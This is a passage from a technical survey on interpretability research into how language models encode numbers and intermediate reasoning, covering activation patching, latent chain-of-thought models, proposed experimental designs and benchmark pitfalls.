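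Claude can calculate while it writes something unrelated. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers, and the rest of the word at the last layers. When the instructions also included thinking about a topic such as citrus fruits, the arithmetic answer reached the top five readings in 72% of trials, compared with 95% for arithmetic alone.

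A reading could be like a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it, a comparison from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers therefore exchanged the strengths of two tokens in the activations:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the lens directions for the two tokens, c holds the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps those coordinates. If "spider" is at 3 and "ant" at 0, the swap puts "spider" at 0 and "ant" at 3. Claude normally answers 8 when it completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. After this swap, it answered 6.

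The same method failed for numbers. One test checked whether a single swap could change the answers to several different questions. It succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or that its working encoding of a number may not line up with the direction for the number's name. We might expect the second explanation if Claude stores numbers on circles. The patching results support the order of 21, 42 and 49, but it remains unclear whether the later steps use the directions that the lens reads.

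Sonnet 4.5 seems to represent a character count in a word-like form only when it has to report the count or reason about it. In 11 passages, researchers replaced lens readings in the forties with readings in the sixties. For one passage, the model then gave a line's length as 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. But when the model was just continuing the text, the lens found almost no numbers, and the swap didn't change where the model broke the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to break lines, and Sonnet may have a similar one that the lens can't read.

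The model depended less on these word-like encodings when it wrote out its steps. The team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except directions for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this did much less harm when Sonnet wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. The researchers conclude that writing lets the model put down results it would otherwise have to hold internally. But part of the difference may come from the exception for likely outputs, which protects an intermediate result the model is about to write but not one it never writes.

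### Copying activations from written steps

Most patching experiments replace activations at one position, but written reasoning spreads over many tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied activations from every token of a written solution. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 32 simple word problems.

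Each problem came in two versions. One began with a worked example, so the model wrote out its steps, and the other began with an example that gave only the answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is". The team took the output of one attention head at a time, at each token of the written solution, and copied it into the run without steps, just after that phrase. They grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, and chose the three most effective heads for each group.

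Copying activations from single heads had little effect, but copying them from all the chosen heads together moved the answer probabilities towards those of the run with written steps. Activations from a different problem also helped, though less, and random activations didn't. Since activations from a different problem contain the wrong numbers, at least part of what the heads carry must be more general, such as what kind of answer is expected.

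The team then ablated the heads. The table shows what share of the 32 problems the model solved. The last column is for plain sums such as 14 + 312.

| Heads removed | With written steps | Direct answer | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Chosen by copying real activations | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Chosen by copying random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Picked at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

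(The middle two rows are for heads chosen by how close they brought the answer probabilities to those of the written run.)

The chosen heads clearly matter to the written solutions. But heads that merely responded strongly to random activations were almost as important, and the difference between 0% and 12.5% is only four problems. Without the chosen heads, the model sometimes lost the phrase "The answer is", mixed the example into the new problem or garbled numbers. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several ways rather than as a circuit for reasoning alone. Their experiment can't separate the written words from the model's unwritten computation, because the copied activations contain both.

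### Which patterns in continuous reasoning affect the answer?

Latent-reasoning models carry out their intermediate steps as vectors instead of text, so there are no written steps to confuse with the silent ones, but the vectors are easy to misread. The most studied training methods for these models are Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. CODI trains one model both with written steps and with vectors, and trains its activations when it uses vectors to be closer to those when it writes out the steps.

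Earlier researchers had found that, on puzzles that require following a chain of linked categories, Coconut's vectors seemed to cover several possible routes and then narrow to the right one, as in a search. They had also found that CODI's vectors often decoded to the intermediate numbers in word problems, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in models without the supposed mechanism. They trained several versions of GPT-2 small, with up to six latent steps. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. It showed the same narrowing on the puzzles, and its extra positions decoded to intermediate numbers more often than CODI's did. Another version fed vectors back but mixed up the training stages, and its pattern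 ran in the opposite direction. The search-like pattern therefore isn't specific to models that feed vectors back. The scratchpad was also less orderly than it had seemed, because in every model the decoded numbers soon stopped matching the order of the written steps.

To find out whether the models needed the vectors, the team removed them all before the answer.

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, vectors removed | Word problems | Word problems, vectors removed |
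|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on the puzzles, where removing the vectors made almost no difference. Both Coconut and CODI depended heavily on the vectors for word problems, but the readable numbers don't explain this, because the fixed-token model had them too and lost only 5 points.

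Oddly, the version with mixed stages solved more word problems without its vectors than with them. Its training included stages with more of the steps written out, so it may have gone back to writing them. Its accuracy of 39.1% is close to that of the model trained on written steps.

Removing the vectors also can't show how much they influence an answer when they are present. Aswal and colleagues therefore changed the prompt and restored the original activations at selected positions. On word problems, restoring all the vectors brought the output closest to the original in both Coconut versions and CODI, while restoring only one had a small effect. Restoring them had no effect on the puzzles.

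The geometry of the vectors partly matched their influence. On the puzzles, the best prediction of the next vector in Coconut and CODI was a copy of the previous one. On word problems, the vectors changed from step to step, and a fitted function predicted them better than a copy did. The team also found a small set of directions in each vector that most affected the model's error. Ablating these directions lowered accuracy on word problems, while ablating random ones didn't. This links the answer to a small part of each vector but doesn't identify any number or shape in it.

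Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one vector at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters. This changed 10% to 20% or more of the GSM8K answers in several models, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. The steps that mattered most were often in the middle, and the larger models were less affected. In both studies, arithmetic depended on the vectors more than the other task tested did.

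Li and colleagues also measured how a change at one step affected the answer they could decode at each later step. In models that write their reasoning, the main effect usually passed from each step to the next. In models that reason with vectors instead, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. So decoded numbers in the right order would be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer. The comparison is rough, because a written step covers many tokens and the researchers changed the activation at only the last one.

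When a model seems to settle on an answer depends on how this is measured. For yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues scored each step by the smaller of the two probabilities, so 90% yes and 10% no gives 0.1. When they read the probabilities with a fixed answer template, the scores were low from the start, as if the model had already decided. A separate probe of the same vectors gave much higher scores until the last step. The vectors may keep information about the other answer after the output starts to favour one, but the probe doesn't show that the model still uses it.

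### Is the reasoning in the text or in the activations?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default treat reasoning as a sequence of activations and the written text as a partial report of it. Written reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer. Before the model has finished writing, probes can also predict from its activations whether the answer will be correct, and steering a few features can improve reasoning without any written steps.

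Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the answer depends on them by design, as when the model writes a formula for a separate program to solve. They should also matter more when a problem needs more steps than the model can carry out in one forward pass. Pan and colleagues report that written steps help most in mathematics and symbolic logic, and the smaller damage to Sonnet's written GSM8K solutions fits this view.

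Writing out steps may help partly because each extra token gives the model more computation. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain from written steps. Comparing a model with and without a chain of thought can't separate the effect of extra computation from the effects of the text and the activations, because all three change together.

Wang proposes changing each of them separately, with a matched control, while keeping the total computation equal wherever possible. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the test could look like this:

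| What changes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the text | Replace the written "21" with "31" | Change an irrelevant word, keeping the same number of tokens |
| The activations | Leave "21" in the text and patch in the encoding of 31 | A patch of the same size in a random direction |
| The amount of computation | Add meaningless tokens before the answer | No added tokens |

If the model continues with 62 and 69 after the change to the text but not after the patch, it relies on the text. The reverse result would suggest that it relies on the activations. If the added tokens alone provide most of the benefit of written steps, the extra computation they allow is the better explanation. Researchers should decide in advance which results would count against each explanation.

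A model processes its own text through activations, so a patch at the token "21" may change only how the model processes that token. To find out whether the model represents the result separately from the text, a researcher would have to patch later tokens and leave the activation at "21" unchanged.

In Wang's own experiments, which compared methods matched for estimated compute, the best method depended on the task. Methods that change the activations did best on a corrected version of GSM8K, by 1.9 percentage points. On the same task, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse. Methods based on the text did best on questions that required a written search plan, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by 3.4 points. The margins are small, and Wang had chosen each task to represent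 the explanation its result then supported. Still, the MATH result is a reason not to extend the claim in the paper's title to hard mathematics.

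## Which tasks would best test the link between encoding and reasoning?

The best tests are problems with a hidden value that researchers can calculate, where competing explanations of how the model solves the problem predict different answers after the same change to its activations. Many patching experiments don't meet this standard because they copy everything about a number from one prompt to another, so every explanation predicts the same new answer.

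### What a good test needs

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide a good template. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N when it is written in another base B. If D is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, so the answer is 15. The formula suggests hidden values that a model might calculate on the way, such as the quotient N/B^D. The models were right 99.83% of the time on pairs of N and B that they hadn't seen in training, and a probe at the token for D recovered the quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96).

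Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions read from that token, using source prompts that differed in only one of N, B or D. If this route carried the quotient, changing any of the three should change the answer. If it carried only the digit's position, changing N or B should have no effect. Changing N or B never changed the answer, while changing D produced the source's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore did not carry the quotient that the probe had found. Much of the quotient was also recoverable from the same networks before any training.

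This experiment worked because the researchers knew the hidden value, the two accounts predicted different results, and the models could do the task. If a model often fails without any intervention, a failed patch is weak evidence of how the model solves the task.

Tests on language models have two more requirements. The researcher has to control which steps the model writes out, because a model that has already written "x = 5" can read the 5 from the text, and a patch elsewhere may then have no effect. The researcher should also word each problem in several ways, because otherwise the patched subspace may depend on the form of one sentence.

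Researchers can check in advance whether a patch could separate two accounts at all. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show how patching one place at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose part A of a model feeds part B, both normally output 0, and B always copies A's output. One account says the answer's score is b, B's output. Another says it is

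b + a(b − a)

where a is A's output. If a researcher sets A to 2, B also becomes 2 and the extra term is zero. If the researcher sets only B to 2, a is still 0 and the term is again zero. Setting A to 2 and B to 5 makes it 6. Real models aren't this exact, but in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, an interaction of this kind was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places at once.

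The five designs that follow are proposals, and there seem to be no published results for any of them.

### A week of nine days

The prompt describes an invented country with a nine-day week, lists the days' made-up names in order, and asks which day comes a given number of days after another. Three days after the eighth day is the second day, because 8 + 3 = 11 and 11 − 9 = 2. One day after the first day is also the second day, but the sum is 2 instead of 11. A model that rotates around a nine-day circle would represent both answers at the same point, while a model that adds in base ten would first represent two different sums.

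| Period of the circle | Angle for a total of 2 | Angle for a total of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80° | 80° |
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 36° |

Feucht and colleagues used the same idea to show that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base ten. An invented nine-day week would be a stricter test because the model can't have memorised the answers and its training text doesn't number the days the way dates number the months. Nine is also odd, so the circle of period 2 puts totals of 2 and 11 at opposite points, even though they give the same day. It can't separate month totals of 2 and 14, which are both even.

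To decide between the methods, a researcher would find the layer where the model combines the day with the interval, take the part of the activation that represents the answer, and patch it in while the model computes a plain sum. If the model adds in base ten, the patches from the two questions should produce numbers nine apart. The numbers may not be exactly 2 and 11, because the model could number the first day 0. The researcher should work out the numbering from half the questions and test it on the other half.

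If the model rotates a circle, the two patches should have the same effect. Matching effects wouldn't be enough to establish rotation, because the model could also produce them by following the list in the prompt and storing only the name it reaches. The researcher would also have to rotate the circle by 40 degrees and find that each answer moves to the next day, including from the ninth day to the first.

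The model must answer reliably when a total runs past the end of the invented week and wraps round to the start. Llama-3.1-8B may not, since it answered only 68% of month questions correctly when the total was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was between 25 and 36. If totals were no more than 18, they would wrap round the invented week at most once.

### The value of an unknown

Given 3x + 5 = 20, the model has to give the value of 2x + 1 without writing anything first. It could find that x is 5 and use that to get 11, or it could calculate 2 × (20 − 5)/3 + 1 directly from the numbers in the text, without representing x separately. If it represents x, replacing the encoding of 5 with that of 7 should change the answer to 15.

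The source of the patch needs care. If it came from 3x + 5 = 26 with the same question, the answer there would also be 15, so the patch might simply copy the finished answer. A better source is 6x + 2 = 44 with the question "What is x + 2?" Here x is again 7, but each thing the patch might carry over leads to a different result:

| What the patch carries over | New answer to 2x + 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 |
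| The value of x, 7 | 15 |
| The right-hand side, 44 | 27 |
| The value of 6x, 42, in place of 3x | 29 |
| The expression to evaluate, x + 2 | 7 |
| The source's finished answer, 9 | 9 |

Evidence that the model holds x as a separate value would require at least an answer of 15 on most new pairs of equations, with the other results rare. The same subspace should also work when the question asks for another expression, such as 3x − 4. The example is flawed for probing because 5 is both the value of x and a number in the equation. Adding equations such as 3x + 2 = 17 would remove this overlap.

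This test doesn't involve the shape of the encoding, but the researcher could extend it by moving x halfway from 5 to 6 along the curve that the model uses for numbers. The model should answer 12 if its later layers calculate with the position on the curve, since they would treat x as 5.5, and 11 or 13 if they look up separate values. The half-step is useful because it gives a whole-number answer, which the model can express in the usual way.

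Qwen2.5-7B might well fail the first test, since Merin found that it returned to the digits in the text instead of carrying an intermediate value forward. A second version of the task could therefore let the model write "x = 5" before it answers. If changing the written 5 to 7 changes the answer to 15, but no patch has that effect when the model answers immediately, the model probably relies on the written text for the value of x.

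### Points that depend on other points

The next problem describes a figure in which A is at (2, 3), B is at (6, 5), and M is the midpoint of AB. The step from M to D is the same as the step from A to B, and E is the reflection of A in the x-axis. The researcher changes the model's internal representation of B to (8, 5), leaves the text unchanged, and asks for each of the other points in separate runs.

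| Change inside the model | M | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | (8, 6) | (2, −3) |
| Move B to (8, 5) | (5, 4) | (11, 6) | (2, −3) |
| Move M to (5, 4), if the model builds D from M | (5, 4) | (9, 6) | (2, −3) |
| Move M to (5, 4), if it works out D from A and B | (5, 4) | (8, 6) | (2, −3) |

Moving B can show that the model uses a stored position for B, but not that it represents a figure, because a model that just averages the x-coordinates and then the y-coordinates would also change M to (5, 4). Moving M is more informative. If D moves too, the model has computed D from a point it worked out itself, as it would when constructing a figure.

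Even then, the model might store each point as a pair of separate numbers. If it arranges positions as on a plane, the same change in the activation should move any point two units to the right. The researcher could estimate that change from a point at (1, 7) and another at (3, 7), and apply it to B. The result would support an inner figure only if the change also moved both M and D correctly on new problems and left E where it is. If the change works only for the points used to estimate it, the model probably stores the positions as separate labels.

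### Two operations in either order

Rotating the point (1, 2) by 90° anticlockwise gives (−2, 1), and reflecting that in the x-axis gives (−2, −1). Reflecting first gives (1, −2), and rotating that gives (2, 1). The starting point matters because (1, 2) has a different image under each of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, while (1, 1) has only four images.

A model asked to rotate and reflect a point could apply the operations one after the other or combine them first. Rotating 90° counterclockwise and then reflecting in the x-axis is equivalent to a single reflection in the line y = −x, and so is reflecting in the y-axis and then making the same rotation. A model that combines the operations should therefore represent these two instructions in the same way, whatever the point, whereas a model that works step by step would usually compute different intermediate points.

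A patch can distinguish the two methods. Suppose the source prompt reflects (3, 5) in the y-axis, giving (−3, 5), and then rotates it 90° clockwise, giving (5, 3). Together, these operations reflect the point in the line y = x. The target prompt rotates (1, 2) 90° anticlockwise and then reflects it in the x-axis. If the patch carries over the combined operation, the model should answer (2, 1). If it carries over the halfway point, the model should reflect (−3, 5) in the x-axis and answer (−3, −5). Copying the source's answer would give (5, 3), and a patch with no effect would leave the answer at (−2, −1).

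Researchers would need to find one of the first two results on most new points and pairs of operations, because a few correct answers could come from chance or general damage. They should also patch the point and the operation together, since the effect of one depends on the other here. If the model gives the same answer for both orders even without a patch, it is ignoring the order, and the experiment can't show how it combines the operations.

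### A triangle described in three ways

The last design patches activations between problems written in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form. The source and target should be different problems, because two versions of the same problem have the same right answer, so patching between them would show little. For example, the target could be a Euclidean problem that asks for the area of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 (the answer is 30). The source could give the corners of a different triangle, (2, 1), (10, 1) and (2, 16), and ask for the length of its longest side (the answer is 17).

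The source triangle has shorter sides of 8 and 15, so its area is 60. The target's answer should change to 60 if the patch carries over the triangle, to 13 (the longest side of the target's original triangle) if it carries over the question, and to 17 if it carries over the source's answer. Neither 8 nor 15 appears in the source text, so the patch can't produce 60 just by copying numbers from that text.

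The test should compare patches from one form to another with patches within the same form. If both work about equally well in every direction, the forms share an encoding of the triangle's dimensions. If only patches within a form work, the model probably represents each version separately. Success across forms still wouldn't show that the model has an inner figure, because two lengths are enough to calculate the area. Testing for an inner figure requires problems with several dependent points, like the one with M and D.

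The choice of model matters because, in tests by Jawandhia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rarely solved a problem in all three forms, while GPT-OSS 20B usually did. Both models have public weights. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning, so researchers would have to patch its activations while it reads the problem and then check whether its written solution uses the new triangle.

Mistakes that recur across versions of a problem could provide further evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to all three versions of 63% of the problems, and that answer was right for 40% of the problems and wrong for 23%. The model could have encoded all three versions in the same mistaken way, but it could also have used the same faulty formula for each.

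### What each design could show

The table compares the designs with the kinds of evidence described earlier. It groups probes with tests of separable classes because both show only that information is available.

| Design | Probe | Ablation | Changed encoding | Components | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-day week | Day or base-ten total | Harms day questions and, if the model adds, plain sums | Totals nine apart, or one shared effect | Neurons that also add plain numbers | Errors after the ninth day if the model adds |
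| Unknown x | Value of x | Harms 2x + 1 but not copying the 20 | 11 becomes 15 | Heads that carry x to the answer | 12 when x is halfway from 5 to 6 |
| Dependent points | Position of M | Harms D but not E | D becomes (9, 6) when M moves | Heads that read M to find D | An error in M also appears in D |
| Two operations | Halfway point or combined operation | Harms pairs of operations more than single ones | (2, 1) or (−3, −5) | Parts that combine operations or move points | More errors on pairs if the model works step by step |
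| Three forms | Side lengths in each form | Harms all three forms | 30 becomes 60 | The same heads and neurons in each form | The same mistake in each form |

The results within a row would support each other. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The designs for x and the dependent points come closest to testing geometry itself, because they include changes whose results depend on the distances between encodings.

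### How benchmarks score methods on arithmetic

Benchmarks already use patching to compare interpretability methods, though on a simpler question. The best known, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has four main tasks, including arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. In one part, researchers try to find the subspace that holds a named variable, which for addition is the carry.

In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the model should carry a one. In 30 + 47, there is no carry. If researchers have found the subspace that encodes the carry, copying its values from the second sum to the first should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the IIA, the share of these patches that give the predicted answer. To make scores comparable, the benchmark fixes the pairs of prompts, words each sum in six ways and keeps some test questions private. It counts only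 prompts that the model answers correctly without a patch.

A patch with no effect would still score about 25%, because half the pairs are random and the predicted answer for half of those is the original one. In the non-random pairs, the predicted answer always differs from the original. The scores in the table are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
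|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 26% (26%) | 26% (26%) |
| Whole activation | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | – | 53% (65%) |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | 38% (46%) | 52% (64%) |

The fourth row comes from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The nonlinear step clearly improved results on facts about cities but not on the carry. The method in the last row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026). The researcher doesn't need a complete algorithm for the task, only a list of possible answers, such as 32 and 42, and the answer each patch should produce. The target probabilities come from the model itself.

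None of these methods found a convincing representation of the carry. They did much better on multiple-choice questions, where DAS reached 91% at its best layer in Llama for the position of the right option. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may encode the carry nonlinearly or may have no carry variable. The second explanation fits the evidence that Llama adds using circular representations of numbers, which need no separate carrying step. If there is no carry variable, the low scores are correct, and a score of 95% would be a reason to doubt the method.

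A benchmark for the link between encoding and reasoning should score several rival variables on the same sums, such as the carry, the last digit and the angle on each circle, and should include models whose method is known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm and used them to test a measure of whether two models work in the same way. The measure averaged 0.43 between models that sort the list with different algorithms, and 0.01 between models that sort and models that count.

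Researchers could check the nine-day week task in a similar way by building two small transformers, one that rotates a circle and one that adds and then converts the total, and testing whether the proposed patch can distinguish them. If it can't do so when the answer is known, its result on a language model would be weak evidence.

### What could mislead these tests

Tokenisation can change both the method and the score. Llama-3.1-8B reads 25 as one token, while Gemma-2 reads it as two, a 2 and a 5. Mueller and colleagues think this explains the difference between the two models on the carry. Tokenisation would also affect the equation, because a model that writes digit by digit begins both 11 and 15 with a 1, so a patch can succeed without changing the first token. Researchers should score the whole answer and check that the patch still has an effect when the model writes the second digit.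 The made-up names of the days should all have the same number of tokens.

Memorised answers are a greater risk for the equation and the midpoint, which resemble common textbook exercises, than for the invented week. A model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to calculate the hidden value, so a patch could fail even though the model would calculate that value in a less familiar problem. Unusual numbers help, as does testing on combinations that weren't used to find the subspace. The wording of the answers matters too. On multiple-choice questions, Muratore and Mathis's subspace for the position of the right option worked perfectly when they changed the option labels to lowercase letters. When the target prompt had digits as labels, it worked less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of those questions correctly.

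A search for the wrong shape can miss a real encoding. For example, a search for circles with numbers in the order 1, 2, 3 misses the encoding in a model that multiplies. In the nine-day week, circles of period 9 and 10 are also easy to confuse over a few days, because each day is a step of 40 degrees on one and 36 degrees on the other. Researchers should compare several shapes on totals beyond 9, where the two circles differ more.

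Trying many shapes makes false positives likely. With 32 layers, 10 token positions and 6 periods, there are 1,920 tests, and about 96 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example from AI, in which the activations of a language model with random weights seemed to encode whether film reviews were positive. Researchers can guard against such results by correcting for the number of tests and running the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

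Researchers can also choose a subspace because it gives the result they want. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that a learned direction often changes a model's output more than replacing the whole activation does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction moved the answer to a question about a film review three times as far as the whole activation did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

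effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

If the whole has an effect of 1 and the part an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2, so the part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. That larger effect came largely from the training goal, which kept rewarding a bigger change. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

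This comparison works only if copying the whole activation should produce the predicted answer. For the equation, a suitable source is 3x + 5 = 26 with the same question, because copying its whole activation should give 15. The patch from 6x + 2 = 44 is still needed to show that the subspace holds x and not the finished answer. Another safeguard is to choose the subspace without looking at its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this by looking for parts of the activation that vary independently.

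It also helps to find a subspace on one set of prompts and test it on another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses different prompts for discovery, validation and the final test. Kadu and colleagues went further when they tested whether the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small depended on another head. They registered limits on the size of the dependence before repeating the experiment on 24 new prompts, and the results fell within those limits in all eight sentence templates. For the equation, researchers could register the layer, tokens, subspace and predicted answer of 15 before patching any test problems.
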